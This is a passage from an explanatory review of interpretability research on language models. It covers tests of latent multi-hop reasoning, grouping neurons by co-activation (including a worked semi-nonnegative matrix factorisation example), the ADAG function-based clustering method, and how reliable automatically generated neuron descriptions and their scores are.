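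Yang, Gribovskaya and colleagues tested the two steps separately in *Do Large Language Models Latently Perform Multi-Hop Reasoning?* (2024). To test the first, they took prompts such as "The mother of the singer of 'Superstition' is", replaced the description of Stevie Wonder with a description of someone else, and measured how the model's internal recall of Wonder changed. To test the second, they measured whether stronger recall made the model use its stored information about him more consistently. On average, the evidence was substantial for the first step and moderate for the second, although for some types of question the model appeared to use both steps in more than 80% of prompts. Only the evidence for the first step was stronger in larger models.

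Another approach is to remove questions that allow a shortcut. Researchers can search the training text and discard questions whose first and last entities appear together. Few documents are likely to mention Scarlett Johansson alongside the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year she was born, so a question linking the two is less likely to allow a shortcut than one about Lennon. Researchers can also delete the song from the question about "Imagine" and see whether the model still answers "Yoko Ono". If it does, it may be guessing a famous spouse. They need to check that the model knows each fact separately too, as Khandelwal and Pavlick did.

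Sometimes the order of the premises has to vary as well as the names. *Opening the Black Box* also reports a study of arithmetic in which models ignored the order of operations even where it mattered. They did well as long as the questions followed a fixed template, but their accuracy collapsed when the researchers shuffled the premises.

Newer question sets record the intermediate answers too. For *Omanic* (2026), annotators broke each of 967 four-step test questions into four simpler questions with answers. Researchers can use these to find the step where a model fails, or to decide which intermediate concepts to look for in its activations. The annotations don't rule out shortcuts, because a model can answer all four simpler questions correctly and still reach the final answer another way.

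Searching the training text is also unreliable. In *Lessons from Studying Two-Hop Latent Reasoning*, Balesni, Korbak and Evans (2024) argue that filtering documents on the scale of a pretraining corpus is too difficult to support firm conclusions about memorisation, so they invented the facts instead. In their data, Russ is married to Hay, who was born in a city called Showing. The model can't have taken the answer to "In which city was Russ's spouse born?" from anything it had read before.

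Balesni and colleagues created 693 such chains and fine-tuned four models on them, including Llama 3 8B and GPT-4o. For 450 chains, the training data contained the single facts and the combined question, so that the models could learn to combine facts. For the other 243, it contained only the single facts, and the researchers kept the combined questions for the test.

### What artificial inputs can miss

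All four models recalled the single facts, and they could usually combine them when allowed to write out their reasoning. When they had to answer at once, they did no better than chance. Balesni and colleagues considered whether the facts were stored in the wrong order, since a model can't look up Hay's birthplace in an early layer if it identifies Hay only in a later one. They retrained Llama 3 8B to learn the first facts in layers 0 to 12 and the second facts in layers 12 to 24, but it still failed. Training it to represent the intermediate person at layer 10 did not help either.

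The same models succeeded when the two invented facts appeared in the same training document or in the same prompt. They also often succeeded when one fact was invented and the other came from ordinary pretraining. For example, after learning that Kevin's favourite programming language is Python, a model could often say who created Kevin's favourite programming language. The failure therefore depended on how the models had acquired the facts, and doesn't show a general inability to combine two facts internally. The experiments used models from 2024, and Balesni and colleagues could not establish how the ability changes with model size.

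Artificial pictures carry a similar risk. A wheel pasted onto a plain grey background is unlike most of the photographs an image network was trained on, so a car neuron may fail to fire because the picture is unusual and not because the car's body is missing. Pasting a whole car onto the same background helps to separate these explanations, because if the neuron then fires, the background alone did not prevent it from firing. Wilam took a different precaution with generated code, discarding the snippets that the model predicted least well.

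The question about Kevin is a useful compromise because the model cannot have memorised the combined answer, which depends on an invented fact, but the second step still uses knowledge the model learned in training.

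## Finding groups of neurons that fire together

Researchers can run the model on a chosen set of inputs, record the activation of every neuron in a layer, and look for neurons that fire on the same inputs. They don't have to decide in advance which concepts to look for, but the groups they find depend on the inputs, how many groups they ask for, and how many neurons each group may contain.

### Correlated neurons

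The simplest measure of co-activation is the correlation ρ between two neurons' activations over many inputs. It is 1 if the two rise and fall in step, 0 if they have no linear relation, and −1 if one falls in step as the other rises. *Emergent Specialization* (2025), a study of neurons that affect how language models predict rare tokens, turns the correlation into a distance:

D = 1 − |ρ|

A clustering algorithm then starts with each neuron in its own cluster and merges clusters step by step, keeping them as compact as possible. Because the formula ignores the sign of the correlation, two neurons whose activations always move in opposite directions also count as close.

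Correlations between related neurons can be weak. *Emergent Semantic Role Understanding in Language Models* (2026) examines MLP neurons that respond to semantic roles, such as the person who performs an action. The average correlation was about 0.24 between neurons for the same role and 0.10 between neurons for different roles. Because these averages are so close, any cut-off for grouping neurons is somewhat arbitrary.

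This kind of clustering also puts each neuron in only one cluster, which doesn't suit polysemantic neurons. A neuron that responds to both cars and dogs should belong to a group for each.

### Semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation

Shafran and colleagues allow for this overlap by using semi-nonnegative matrix factorisation (SNMF). They record the activations of one MLP layer in a matrix A, with a row for each neuron and a column for each token, and approximate it by a product of two smaller matrices:

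A ≈ ZY

Each column of Z describes a group by giving every neuron a weight in it. Each column of Y describes a token by giving the strength of every group on that token. If the researcher asks for k groups, the activations on token t are therefore approximately

aₜ ≈ y₁ₜz₁ + y₂ₜz₂ + … + yₖₜzₖ

The numbers in Y can't be negative, so groups can only be added together on a token, not subtracted. The weights in Z can be positive or negative, because MLP activations are often negative.

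*Convex and Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorizations* (Ding, Li and Jordan, 2008) introduced SNMF as a looser form of k-means clustering. K-means assigns each item to exactly one cluster, so each column of the matrix Y has a single 1 and zeros elsewhere. SNMF allows any nonnegative numbers in Y, so a token can belong to several groups to different degrees.

#### An example with four neurons

Suppose a layer has four neurons, and a researcher records these invented activations on four words:

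| | goal | referee | bank | sponsor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron 1 | 2 | 4 | 0 | 2 |
| Neuron 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| Neuron 3 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 3 |
| Neuron 4 | −1 | −2 | 0 | −1 |

Two groups reproduce the table exactly. One responds to sport and the other to money, and their weights on the four neurons are

z(sport) = (2, 1, 0, −1)

z(money) = (0, 1, 3, 0)

Their strengths on the four words are

y(sport) = (1, 2, 0, 1)

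y(money) = (0, 0, 1, 1)

"Sponsor" contains both groups at strength 1, and adding their weights gives (2, 2, 3, −1), the last column of the table. Neuron 2 belongs to both groups, so a researcher who looked at it alone would see a neuron that fires on every word.

In practice, the researcher knows only A and has to find both Z and Y. The algorithm starts from random numbers and alternates between two steps. In one, it holds Y fixed and finds the best Z:

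Z ← AYᵀ(YYᵀ + λI)⁻¹

This is ordinary linear regression, with a small constant λ for numerical stability. For each neuron, it finds the weights that best predict the neuron's activations from the strengths of the groups. For neuron 2, the strengths above give weights of 1 and 1.

In the other step, the algorithm holds Z fixed and multiplies every entry of Y by a factor that reduces the error:

Y ← Y ⊙ √( ([ZᵀA]₊ + [ZᵀZ]₋Y) / ([ZᵀA]₋ + [ZᵀZ]₊Y) )

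The symbol ⊙ means entry-by-entry multiplication, and the subscripts + and − select the sizes of the positive and negative entries. Suppose the current strength of the sport group on "referee" is 1, when it should be 2. The dot product of the group's weights with the word's activations is 2×4 + 1×2 + 0×0 + (−1)×(−2) = 12. The current strength accounts for only 6 of this, since the dot product of the weights with themselves is 6. The update multiplies the strength by √(12/6), raising it to about 1.41. If Z stays the same, further updates raise it to 1.68, then 1.83, and closer to 2 each time.

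Multiplying a strength by a positive factor can't make it negative, but a strength that reaches zero stays at zero. *Exact and Heuristic Algorithms for Semi-Nonnegative Matrix Factorization* (Gillis and Kumar, 2014) lists this among the method's drawbacks, along with slow convergence and no guarantee of reaching even a local optimum. Shafran and colleagues found that the starting point made little difference to the quality of the groups, but the algorithm needed an average of 3,325 rounds when it started from random numbers and 1,484 when it started from a k-means solution.

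#### Keeping the groups small

Without a further restriction, every neuron could have some weight in every group. So at each training step, Shafran and colleagues kept only the p% of weights in each column of Z with the largest absolute values and set the rest to zero. They used 1% for the larger models and 5% for GPT-2. Gemma-2-2B has 9,216 neurons in each MLP layer, so each of its groups has about 92 neurons.

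The limit on group size matters because requiring nonnegative coefficients is a weak constraint on its own. Gillis and Kumar prove that any factorisation into k directions, with coefficients of either sign, can be rewritten as an SNMF with k + 1 directions. The proof adds one direction equal to minus the sum of the others, so that all k + 1 directions sum to zero. Adding the same constant to all of a token's coefficients then leaves the product unchanged, and a large enough constant makes them all nonnegative. A close fit is therefore no evidence that a layer builds its activations by adding up parts. But the extra direction would usually involve far more neurons than the limit on group size allows.

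In matrix form, the vector that a group writes to the residual stream is

f = W_V z

Multiplying f by the model's final output matrix, as in the logit lens, shows which words the group promotes or suppresses directly. The rows of Y show the tokens on which each group is strongest. In Llama 3.1 8B, Shafran and colleagues found a group for forms of "resonate", one for words such as "enacted" and "establishing", and one for historical records.

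### Tests of detection and steering

Shafran and colleagues tested whether the groups respond to the concepts named in their descriptions. OpenAI's language model GPT-4o-mini described each group based on the tokens most strongly associated with it, then wrote five sentences that express the concept and five neutral ones. For each sentence, the researchers recorded the highest cosine similarity between the group's weights and the activations on any token. They averaged these values for each set of sentences, divided the concept average by the neutral average, and took the logarithm. The result is positive if the group matches the concept sentences better.

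More than 75% of the groups had a positive score across layers of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma-2-2B and GPT-2 Small, but the scores varied a lot. In Llama, the average was 2.99 in layer 0 but 0.48 in layer 31, with a standard deviation of 0.62. Overall, the groups scored about as well as features from large public SAEs or somewhat better. They scored higher than features from SAEs that the researchers trained on the same small dataset with the same number of features.

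The test is easy to pass, however, because GPT-4o-mini is instructed to write neutral sentences "on a completely unrelated topic". A group of neurons that responds to any sentence about football would pass the test for the concept of a penalty kick.

To steer the model, the researchers amplified each group at seven strengths, in both directions, and generated eight continuations of "I think that" each time. GPT-4o-mini rated the continuations from 0 to 2 for fluency and for how well they expressed the concept. The final score was the harmonic mean of the two ratings at the best setting. On a balanced sample of 50 examples, GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a rank correlation of 0.8 with human ratings.

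SNMF groups steered better than SAE features in every layer tested in Llama and Gemma. They also often matched or beat difference-in-means, a supervised method that takes the average activation on sentences with a concept and subtracts the average on neutral sentences. The comparison did not include GPT-2. The scores were still low. In Llama, SNMF averaged 0.10 out of a possible 2 in layer 0 and 0.45 in layer 23.

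One limitation of the comparison with SAEs is that Shafran and colleagues picked 100 features at random from each public SAE, so it measures how well a typical feature steers but not how well the best ones do. In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) instead selected features from SAEs for Gemma 2 9B. They matched features to the tags that users had given to posts on Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites, and kept those that had a measurable effect on the output. These features steered almost as well as a fine-tuned model, but less well than a simple prompt.

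The SAEs trained on the same data as SNMF had the opposite problem. They had only 100 features and a small dataset, so their training was unstable and many features never fired. The researchers trained 252 SAEs and picked the best ones, but the result mainly shows that SNMF works better with little data. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, describes SNMF as competitive with SAEs in small evaluations and notes that large, systematic comparisons are still rare.

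### The weekday neurons

Shafran and colleagues used the days of the week to study how groups relate to each other. They had a language model write 200 sentences about days, months and other units of time, and factorised the activations of GPT-2 Small into 400 groups. Then they factorised the matrix of groups itself:

Z ≈ Z′Y′

Here Z′ has only 200 columns, so each original group becomes a combination of fewer, broader ones. They repeated this to get 100 and then 50 groups, and adjusted all the matrices together so that their product still reproduced the original activations. Linking each broad group to the narrower ones it helps reproduce gives a tree. In the tree for days, groups for single days lead to broader ones, including a weekend group that responds to "Saturday", "Sunday" and "weekend", and finally to a general group for days of the week.

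The mergers that reduce the 400 groups to 50 make sense. This is more informative than the fact that they form a tree, which would happen with any data.

The researchers found the core neurons that all seven days share by counting how many of the strongest neurons in each group also appear in each other group. The groups for the days shared few neurons with randomly chosen groups, and the Saturday and Sunday groups shared more neurons with each other than with the weekday groups.

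They then tested the effect of these neurons in GPT-2 Large. After the prompt "I think that", they amplified either the neurons shared by all seven days or those exclusive to one day, and measured how the logit of each day's name changed. A logit is a token's score before the model converts scores into probabilities.

| Amplified neurons | Mon | Tue | Wed | Thu | Fri | Sat | Sun |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
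| Shared by all days | 5.8 | 5.7 | 5.4 | 5.8 | 6.0 | 5.4 | 4.7 |
| Only Monday | 2.0 | −0.8 | −1.0 | −1.2 | −0.8 | −1.1 | −0.1 |
| Only Tuesday | −3.3 | 0.5 | −2.2 | −2.4 | −2.4 | −3.2 | −2.8 |
| Only Wednesday | −2.7 | −3.2 | 2.5 | −2.7 | −4.3 | −3.2 | −2.7 |
| Only Thursday | −0.9 | −1.0 | 0.6 | 4.5 | −0.1 | −1.7 | −0.5 |
| Only Friday | −2.9 | −2.8 | −2.7 | −1.6 | 1.3 | −1.9 | −2.6 |
| Only Saturday | −0.2 | −0.7 | −0.1 | −0.7 | −0.5 | 2.4 | 0.7 |
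| Only Sunday | −0.4 | −1.7 | −1.6 | −2.0 | −0.8 | −0.8 | 2.6 |

The shared neurons raised the logits of all seven days by 4.7 to 6.0. An increase of 5.8 makes a token about 330 times more probable relative to a token whose logit doesn't change. Each set of exclusive neurons raised the logit of its own day, and the sets lowered the logits of the other days in 40 of 42 cases. The exceptions were Thursday's neurons, which also raised Wednesday by 0.6, and Saturday's, which also raised Sunday by 0.7. Tuesday's neurons raised "Tuesday" by only 0.5 and lowered every other day by at least 2.2, so they favour Tuesday mostly by suppressing the others.

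This is causal evidence that the two sets of neurons have different effects, which counts of shared neurons could not provide. But the table covers only the names of days, so it doesn't show whether the shared neurons also raise "January" or "yesterday", in which case they would represent time more generally. It also doesn't show how much amplifying an equal number of random neurons would change the same logits. Shafran and colleagues amplified the sets separately, so the experiment doesn't test whether the effects of the shared neurons and Monday's exclusive neurons add up when both are active. The tree comes from GPT-2 Small and the interventions from GPT-2 Large, so the interventions don't test the particular groups in the tree.

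#### Broader groups and their parts

Days of the week are an unusually tidy set of concepts. For a broader test, Shafran and colleagues started from 50 random nouns, looked up related concepts such as the parts of a car, and had a language model write 873 sentences about them. They factorised activations from Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma-2-2B into 500 groups and then into 200 broader ones. They counted a narrow group as the child of a broad one if it accounted for at least 2.5% of the total weight linking the broad group to all 500 narrow groups.

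The researchers amplified every parent and child separately on 20 prompts and recorded which tokens rose most. Coverage is the share of the children's top 10 tokens that also appear among the parent's top 50. It averaged 0.46 for 93 parents in Llama and 0.37 for 67 parents in Gemma. When they replaced the true children with random groups, coverage fell to 0.05 in Llama and 0.00 in Gemma. Children of the same parent shared almost no top tokens, so they were not near-copies of each other.

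Shafran and colleagues conclude that the hierarchy is a property of the MLP layer rather than a product of the factorisation. The comparison with random groups doesn't establish this, because the algorithm fits the parents so that combinations of them reproduce the children. A parent is therefore likely to resemble its children and promote some of the same words, even if the model never uses the broader concept. A stricter comparison would add together unrelated groups and measure how well the sum covers their separate effects.

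#### One layer, several levels

All 400 narrow groups and all 50 broad ones describe the same activations in the same MLP layer, so the levels of these trees are not layers of the network. The weekend group, for example, comes no later in the computation than the Saturday group. The results show that related concepts share neurons within a layer and that the shared neurons can promote what the concepts have in common, but they do not show that one layer builds on another.

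### Number of groups, sparsity and data

There is no rule for choosing the correct number of groups. With too few, the algorithm merges separate concepts, which is the intended effect in the weekday tree. Raising the number from 100 to 400 generally improved detection but worsened it in layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, perhaps because the data contained fewer than 400 concepts that this layer distinguishes. Shafran and colleagues tested at most 500 groups, whereas public SAEs have many thousands of features.

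Using more groups doesn't always make each one narrower. In *From Directions to Regions*, Shafran, Ronen and colleagues (2026) divided the residual stream activations of Gemma-2-2B and Llama 3.1 8B into 1,000, 8,000 or 32,000 regions, each a group of similar activation vectors rather than neurons. Some regions were narrow, such as one for the word "National", while others covered a broad theme such as film genres. As the number of regions grew, most became narrow in Gemma, but most remained broad in Llama even with 32,000. A researcher who uses the same number of groups in two models may therefore find single words in one and whole topics in the other.

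A strict limit on group size makes it clearer which neurons belong to a group, but it may cut off neurons that contribute a little to many concepts. In Llama, keeping 1% of the weights gave the best average steering score in all five layers tested. Shafran and colleagues also call 1% the best setting for detection, but keeping 10% gave a higher average in four of six layers. The differences were small compared with the variation between groups.

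The data matter most, because the algorithm, like any analysis of recorded activations, can only separate groups that vary separately in the data. In the example with four neurons, the researcher could separate sport from money because "goal" involves only sport and "bank" only money. If every word had involved both, as "sponsor" does, the two would have formed one group. The main tests of SNMF used only 200 sentences about 20 concepts, so many of the groups may be specific to those sentences.

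### Groups that only share a topic

The most common error is to mistake a shared topic for a shared concept. Neurons for "goal", "referee" and "stadium" will all be active in articles about football, so they may be grouped together even if they have different functions. A language model asked to describe the group will probably call it "football". The factorisation does not distinguish such a group from one whose neurons jointly represent a concept.

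Topics may also affect which neurons a model uses for a concept. *Archetypal contexts in the neurons of language models* (2026) reports that most neurons in a middle layer each contribute to many types of context, topics and languages, and that contexts share neurons with the topics in which they usually occur. The paper suggests this helps the model predict text, because the usual topic is the best guess when nothing else is known. If so, two concepts can share neurons because they often appear in the same texts, even if neither is part of the other.

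Evidence from Python code suggests the same. *Calibrated concept profiles* (2026) compared the sets of neurons for 14,196 pairs of language constructs and built-in names. Clustering the constructs and names by shared neurons recovered categories such as built-in functions, exceptions and warnings. It did not group constructs with the parts they must contain, which would suggest composition. Among pairs from different categories, those that shared the most neurons included the "global" statement and the "globals" function, which do similar jobs but also have similar names.

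Near-miss inputs can expose some of these errors. If a group responds equally to sentences about Monday and to the same sentences about Tuesday, it represents something broader than Monday. The exclusive weekday neurons pass a similar test at the output, since each promotes one day and suppresses most of the others, even though all seven belong to the same topic. Researchers can also group neurons by their effects instead of by when they fire, which would separate two football neurons that promote different words.

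## Finding groups of neurons that do the same job, and naming them

Researchers can group neurons by the jobs they do by comparing what activates each neuron and how it affects the output. *ADAG* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) automates this comparison. It finds the neurons that contribute to a model's answer, groups those with similar inputs and effects, and names each group. Arora, Wu and colleagues tested it mainly on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, a small open model.

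### Input and output profiles

For each prompt, ADAG adds up the model's five highest logits and uses attribution to estimate how much each MLP neuron contributes to the total. It keeps the neurons whose contribution exceeds 0.5% of the total. It then describes each of these neurons with two lists of numbers:

input attribution of token i = xᵢ · ∂m/∂xᵢ

output contribution to token j = m · ∂yⱼ/∂m

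Here m is the neuron's activation, xᵢ is the vector for input token i, and yⱼ is the logit of a possible next token j. The first list estimates how much of the activation comes from each input token, and the second estimates how much the neuron raises or lowers the logit of each possible next token. Both lists are approximations because the gradients treat every nonlinear function as a fixed multiplier for the current prompt.

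Researchers more often judge a neuron by the words it fires on and by the logit lens. Arora and colleagues argue that this puts too much weight on the token where the neuron fires. They sampled 128 neurons from each layer of Llama and found that the eight preceding tokens explained most of a neuron's activation only in the first three layers. Early neurons also often affect predictions at later positions. More than half the time, the layer 0 neuron that contributed most to the next word was at an earlier position in the text.

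### Two neurons with opposite effects

To compare two neurons on a prompt, ADAG calculates the cosine similarity of their input lists and, separately, of their output lists. It replaces negative values with zero. If p is the result for inputs and q the result for outputs, it combines them with the harmonic mean:

s = 2pq / (p + q)

The invented numbers below show how this works for three neurons. The first three columns are input attributions, and the last two are output contributions.

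| | capital | state | Dallas | Austin | Texas |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron A | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| Neuron B | 2 | 1 | 2 | −1 | −2 |
| Neuron C | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |

A and B depend on the same words. The dot product of their input lists is 8 and each list has length 3, so their cosine similarity is 8/9, or 0.89. But A promotes both answers and B suppresses both. Their output similarity is −4/5, or −0.8, which becomes zero, so the combined similarity is zero as well. C has the same inputs as B but promotes the answers. Its output similarity to A is 0.8, which gives

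s = 2 × 0.89 × 0.8 / (0.89 + 0.8) ≈ 0.84

ADAG's similarity scores therefore strongly support grouping A with C, but not with B. A simple average of 0.89 and −0.8 would instead give A and B a weak positive similarity of 0.04. If A and B were grouped, amplifying them together in a later experiment would largely cancel their effects on the output, and a researcher might conclude that the group does nothing.

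ADAG repeats the calculation for every prompt in which it kept both neurons and averages the results. Averaging can hide a conflict. If A and B had opposite effects on one prompt but a similarity of 0.84 on another, their average similarity would be 0.42, and ADAG might still put them in the same group.

### Dividing the neurons into groups

The averaged similarities form a network in which each link between two neurons has a strength. ADAG divides this network with spectral clustering, which tries to cut it where the links are weak. If S is the matrix of similarities and D is a diagonal matrix containing the total strength of each neuron's links, the method first calculates the normalised Laplacian:

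L = I − D^(−1/2) S D^(−1/2)

To form k groups, spectral clustering takes the k eigenvectors of the graph Laplacian L with the smallest eigenvalues and uses their entries as coordinates for the neurons. Neurons with strong links to each other tend to get similar coordinates, and k-means then groups the neurons by these coordinates. Each neuron belongs to exactly one group, unlike in the matrix factorisation of Shafran and colleagues.

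Arora and colleagues compared variants of this procedure on questions about state capitals. Each cell in the table gives the figure for 16 groups, then the figure for 64. An opposed pair is two neurons in the same group whose contributions have opposite signs for every candidate answer. Size variation is the standard deviation of the group sizes divided by their average.

| Method | Opposed pairs | Silhouette score | Size variation |
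|---|---|---|---|
| Harmonic mean, normalised (ADAG) | 0.1% / 0.0% | 0.07 / 0.19 | 0.34 / 0.39 |
| Simple mean, negatives set to zero, normalised | 1.3% / 0.5% | −0.10 / 0.14 | 0.25 / 0.40 |
| Simple mean, rescaled to 0–1, normalised | 0.2% / 1.5% | 0.09 / 0.04 | 0.47 / 0.54 |
| Simple mean, rescaled to 0–1, not normalised | 0.1% / 2.0% | 0.07 / 0.16 | 0.97 / 0.95 |
| Harmonic mean, not normalised | 1.3% / 11.7% | 0.09 / 0.20 | 1.91 / 3.05 |
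| K-means on the joined lists | 14.4% / 10.3% | −0.06 / 0.02 | 2.97 / 4.16 |

With 16 groups, the share of opposed pairs is 14.4% for k-means and 0.1% for ADAG. Two other standard algorithms, applied to the same joined lists, gave 14.6% and 20.2%. The harmonic mean accounts for little of this improvement. Every variant that compared inputs and outputs separately had at most 1.3% opposed pairs with 16 groups, and one that used a simple mean also reached 0.1%. The harmonic mean has a clearer advantage with 64 groups. The measure also favours ADAG, because ADAG sets the similarity of opposed neurons to zero before it forms the groups. The measure doesn't count pairs that disagree on four candidate answers out of five.

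#### How distinct the groups are

The silhouette score measures how well the groups are separated. For each neuron, let a be its average distance from the other members of its group, and b its average distance from the members of the nearest other group. The score is

(b − a) / max(a, b)

A neuron's silhouette score is close to 1 if the neuron clearly belongs to its group, 0 if it lies on the border, and negative if it is closer to another group. ADAG's average was 0.07 with 16 groups and 0.19 with 64. A score of 0.07 means that a neuron's own group is only 7% closer than the nearest alternative, so many neurons could plausibly belong to either. The best score of any variant was 0.27, but 5.2% of the pairs in that variant were opposed. These low scores suggest that the neurons form a continuum more than separate groups, at least by this measure of similarity.

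The researcher must also choose the number of groups by hand. Arora and colleagues used 64 for state capitals, 20 for a study of medical advice and 256 for addition. With boundaries between groups this weak, a different number could split a group or move its members to other groups. A claim about a group is stronger if it holds for several numbers of groups.

### Naming a group and scoring the name

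ADAG names groups with a method that OpenAI researchers introduced in 2023. One language model, the explainer, receives examples of when a neuron fires and writes a description. Another, the simulator, receives only the description and predicts the neuron's activity on each token. The description's score is the correlation between predicted and actual activity. According to *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* (2026), the OpenAI researchers applied the method to all 307,200 neurons of GPT-2 XL, and only about 1,000 descriptions scored at least 0.8.

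Even a description that scores 0.8 can be partly wrong. Suppose a neuron's actual activities on "the", "in", "city" and "Dallas" are 0, 0, 1 and 3, and the simulator predicts 0, 0, 10 and 10. The correlation is 0.82, although the description doesn't distinguish "Dallas" from "city", which activates the neuron only a third as strongly. The difference in scale between the predicted and actual activities doesn't affect the correlation.

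Arora and colleagues adapted this method to groups. They average the profiles of a group's members and produce an input description, which covers the words that drive the group, and an output description, which covers the answers it promotes or suppresses. For the input description, they use versions of Llama 8B that other researchers had fine-tuned as an explainer and a simulator. For the output description, Claude Haiku 4.5 is both explainer and simulator, and it predicts each contribution on a scale from −10 to 10. Claude Opus 4.6 then condenses the two descriptions into a label of one to three words, marked with "not" if the group suppresses something.

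To compare these descriptions with human ones, they used eight groups that people had assembled by hand for a question about Texas. An expert annotator saw the same examples as the explainer, and the simulator scored both sets of descriptions. Average scores for the input descriptions were almost equal, at 0.779 for the human and 0.774 for the model. For the output descriptions, the model did better, with 0.812 against 0.648. Results varied between groups, and for the inputs of one that promotes "Austin", the human description scored 0.665 and the automatic one 0.437.

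The comparison favours the model because ADAG generated 20 descriptions of each group and kept the highest-scoring one, while the human's descriptions had no such selection. Generating 20 candidates instead of 5 substantially raised the scores for inputs, so the selection matters. Arora and colleagues also don't describe setting any prompts aside for scoring, whereas *NeuronScope* (2026), which develops a method for describing polysemantic neurons, defines its score on held-out data. The best of 20 descriptions may partly fit quirks of the prompts used to select it, and scoring it on held-out prompts would show how much.

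The final labels can also make the groups look more distinct than they are, because Claude Opus receives the descriptions of all the groups together, with instructions to write "distinctive" labels and to differentiate them where possible. The labels aren't stable either, since Arora and colleagues call group 36 "Los Angeles California" in their steering results but "state tokens" in their descriptions.

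### Sorting descriptions with a language model

Patel, Zhang and Hu (2026), in *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs*, tried a simpler approach, in which a language model groups features by reading their descriptions. They worked with Gemma-2-2B and features from transcoders that each imitate a single MLP block. For every feature in an attribution graph, GPT-5 mini writes a short description from five texts that activate the feature strongly and from the words the feature promotes or suppresses. The same model then forms the groups in three stages:

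1. It sorts the 50 most influential features into named groups, leaving out those that seem irrelevant.
2. It assigns the remaining features to these groups in batches of 50, and rarely creates a new group.
3. It reviews the result, merging equivalent groups, moving misplaced features and dropping irrelevant groups.

The instructions separate features that represent a concept from those that promote the corresponding word, so "Texas" and "say Texas" become different groups. A graph with 40 to 80 features costs about 5 cents to process, and one with about 585 features costs about 60 cents. In questions about state capitals, both this method and ADAG recover a group for the U.S. state that is the intermediate step.

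Patel and colleagues compared their groups with human-made ones on 15 graphs that other researchers had annotated. GPT-5 mini wrote a description of each group and was then tested in two ways. In feature detection, it was given ten feature descriptions and had to pick the one that came from the group. In text detection, it was given ten passages and had to pick the five that activated members of the group.

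| Groups | Feature detection | Text detection | Features per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 66.6% | 81.8% | 4.9 |
| Automatic, top 50 features | 80.8% | 81.7% | 4.0 |
| Automatic, all features | 93.4% | 83.2% | 26.4 |
| Random | 22.1% | 54.7% | – |
| Guessing | 10% | 50% | – |

Both human and automatic groups score far above random ones, so their members share something that a description can convey. The automatic groups' lead in feature detection is less informative, because GPT-5 mini formed them by matching descriptions, and feature detection tests whether descriptions match. In text detection, which uses passages instead, the human and automatic groups score almost the same. With Claude Haiku 4.5 as the judge, the human groups were slightly ahead in text detection, at 72.0% to 70.9%, and the automatic groups kept their lead in feature detection. The wrong options in both tests also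 come from features that the method left out of its groups, often because they seemed irrelevant to the prompt, which makes them easier to rule out.

On the questions about capitals, the method placed 60.2% of transcoder features in groups but only 21.6% of MLP neurons. Patel and colleagues suggest that many neurons don't represent a clean concept. They had already described each neuron's positive and negative activations separately, since different things may trigger each.

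#### Arithmetic

Patel and colleagues also applied the method to about 200 addition problems. Earlier work on language models had found two parallel routes to the answer, one that adds single digits exactly and one that estimates the size of the sum. The automatic groups showed neither route. Of 1,885 group names, 65% described surface tokens such as "plus sign", 29% described promoting a number, and only 12 names, or about 1%, described an arithmetic mechanism.

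But on 20 of these graphs, the groups scored 87% in feature detection and 70% in text detection. Patel and colleagues conclude that such scores measure whether a group is coherent, not whether it reveals how the model works. For example, a group for the digit 4 can be named accurately without helping to explain how the model does addition.

ADAG did better at finding numerical patterns. Using 10,000 addition problems, Arora and colleagues found groups for even sums and for sums near 42. When they switched off a group labelled "correct even operand sums" on 18 + 24, the probabilities of the odd answers 41 and 43 rose to 2.8% and 1.5%, which fits the label. But 42 remained the most likely answer whichever single group they switched off or doubled. ADAG probably did better than Patel and colleagues' method because it compares how neurons behave across many sums, while theirs describes each feature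 from general text. The two studies also used different models and units, so this isn't a controlled comparison.

### How far the scores can be trusted

Some tests of explanations can be passed without reading the explanation. In the single-author preprint *Scoring Explanations Without Reading Them*, Chen (2026) examined a common test in which a language model judges whether marked words fit a feature's description. In stored tests for 500 SAE features of GPT-2 Small, the passages that activated a feature were usually cropped so that the strongest activation fell on the middle word. A rule that answered "yes" whenever the middle word was marked reached a balanced accuracy of 0.979, while the language models that read the description scored 0.838. The records didn't include the marks, so Chen reconstructed them from the software. If the marks on the non-activating passages had been placed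 at random instead, the rule would have scored 0.880.

A score of 0.838 therefore can't establish on its own that a description is informative. The language models may not have used the shortcut, though, since they rarely followed the middle word in the few cases where it pointed to the wrong answer. Chen recommends reporting each score next to that of the best rule that ignores the description, and also testing shuffled descriptions. On ordinary passages cut at random points, one simulator scored 0.331 with the correct descriptions and 0.013 with shuffled ones, so it did use the descriptions there.

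Shuffling would be a useful check on ADAG too. The questions about capitals all have the same form, so a description such as "the name of the city" would predict the input profile of many groups. A high score therefore wouldn't show that the description captures what is special about one group.

Scores for individual features also change a lot when researchers repeat the test with new example texts. In *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow*, van der Ben, Roch and colleagues (2026) scored about 250 SAE features in each of two models, varying one choice at a time. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from lasting differences between features. The reliability of simulator scores was 0.86 in one model and 0.93 in the other when they reworded the descriptions, but fell to about zero in both when they drew new example texts from the same collection. The ten highest-scoring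 features in one draw overlapped with the top ten in another about as much as chance would predict, or less.

Average scores were more stable. In the smaller model, the average simulator score ranged from 0.57 to 0.71 across four collections of text. A researcher can therefore rely on such scores more when describing a whole set of features than when deciding whether to name one group "wheel". These results concern single SAE features, and a group's score may be more stable because its profile averages over several neurons.

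### Misleading names

Researchers knew that convincing names for neurons could be misleading before they automated naming. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) collected the sentences that most strongly activated individual neurons in the language model BERT. Their neurons are entries of the final layer's output vector, not MLP activations. On text from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of song titles. On Wikipedia passages, it seemed to respond to historical events or sentences that begin with a date. On sentences from novels, the top examples described characters taking a document from a briefcase or a card from a pocket, which suggested a third meaning.

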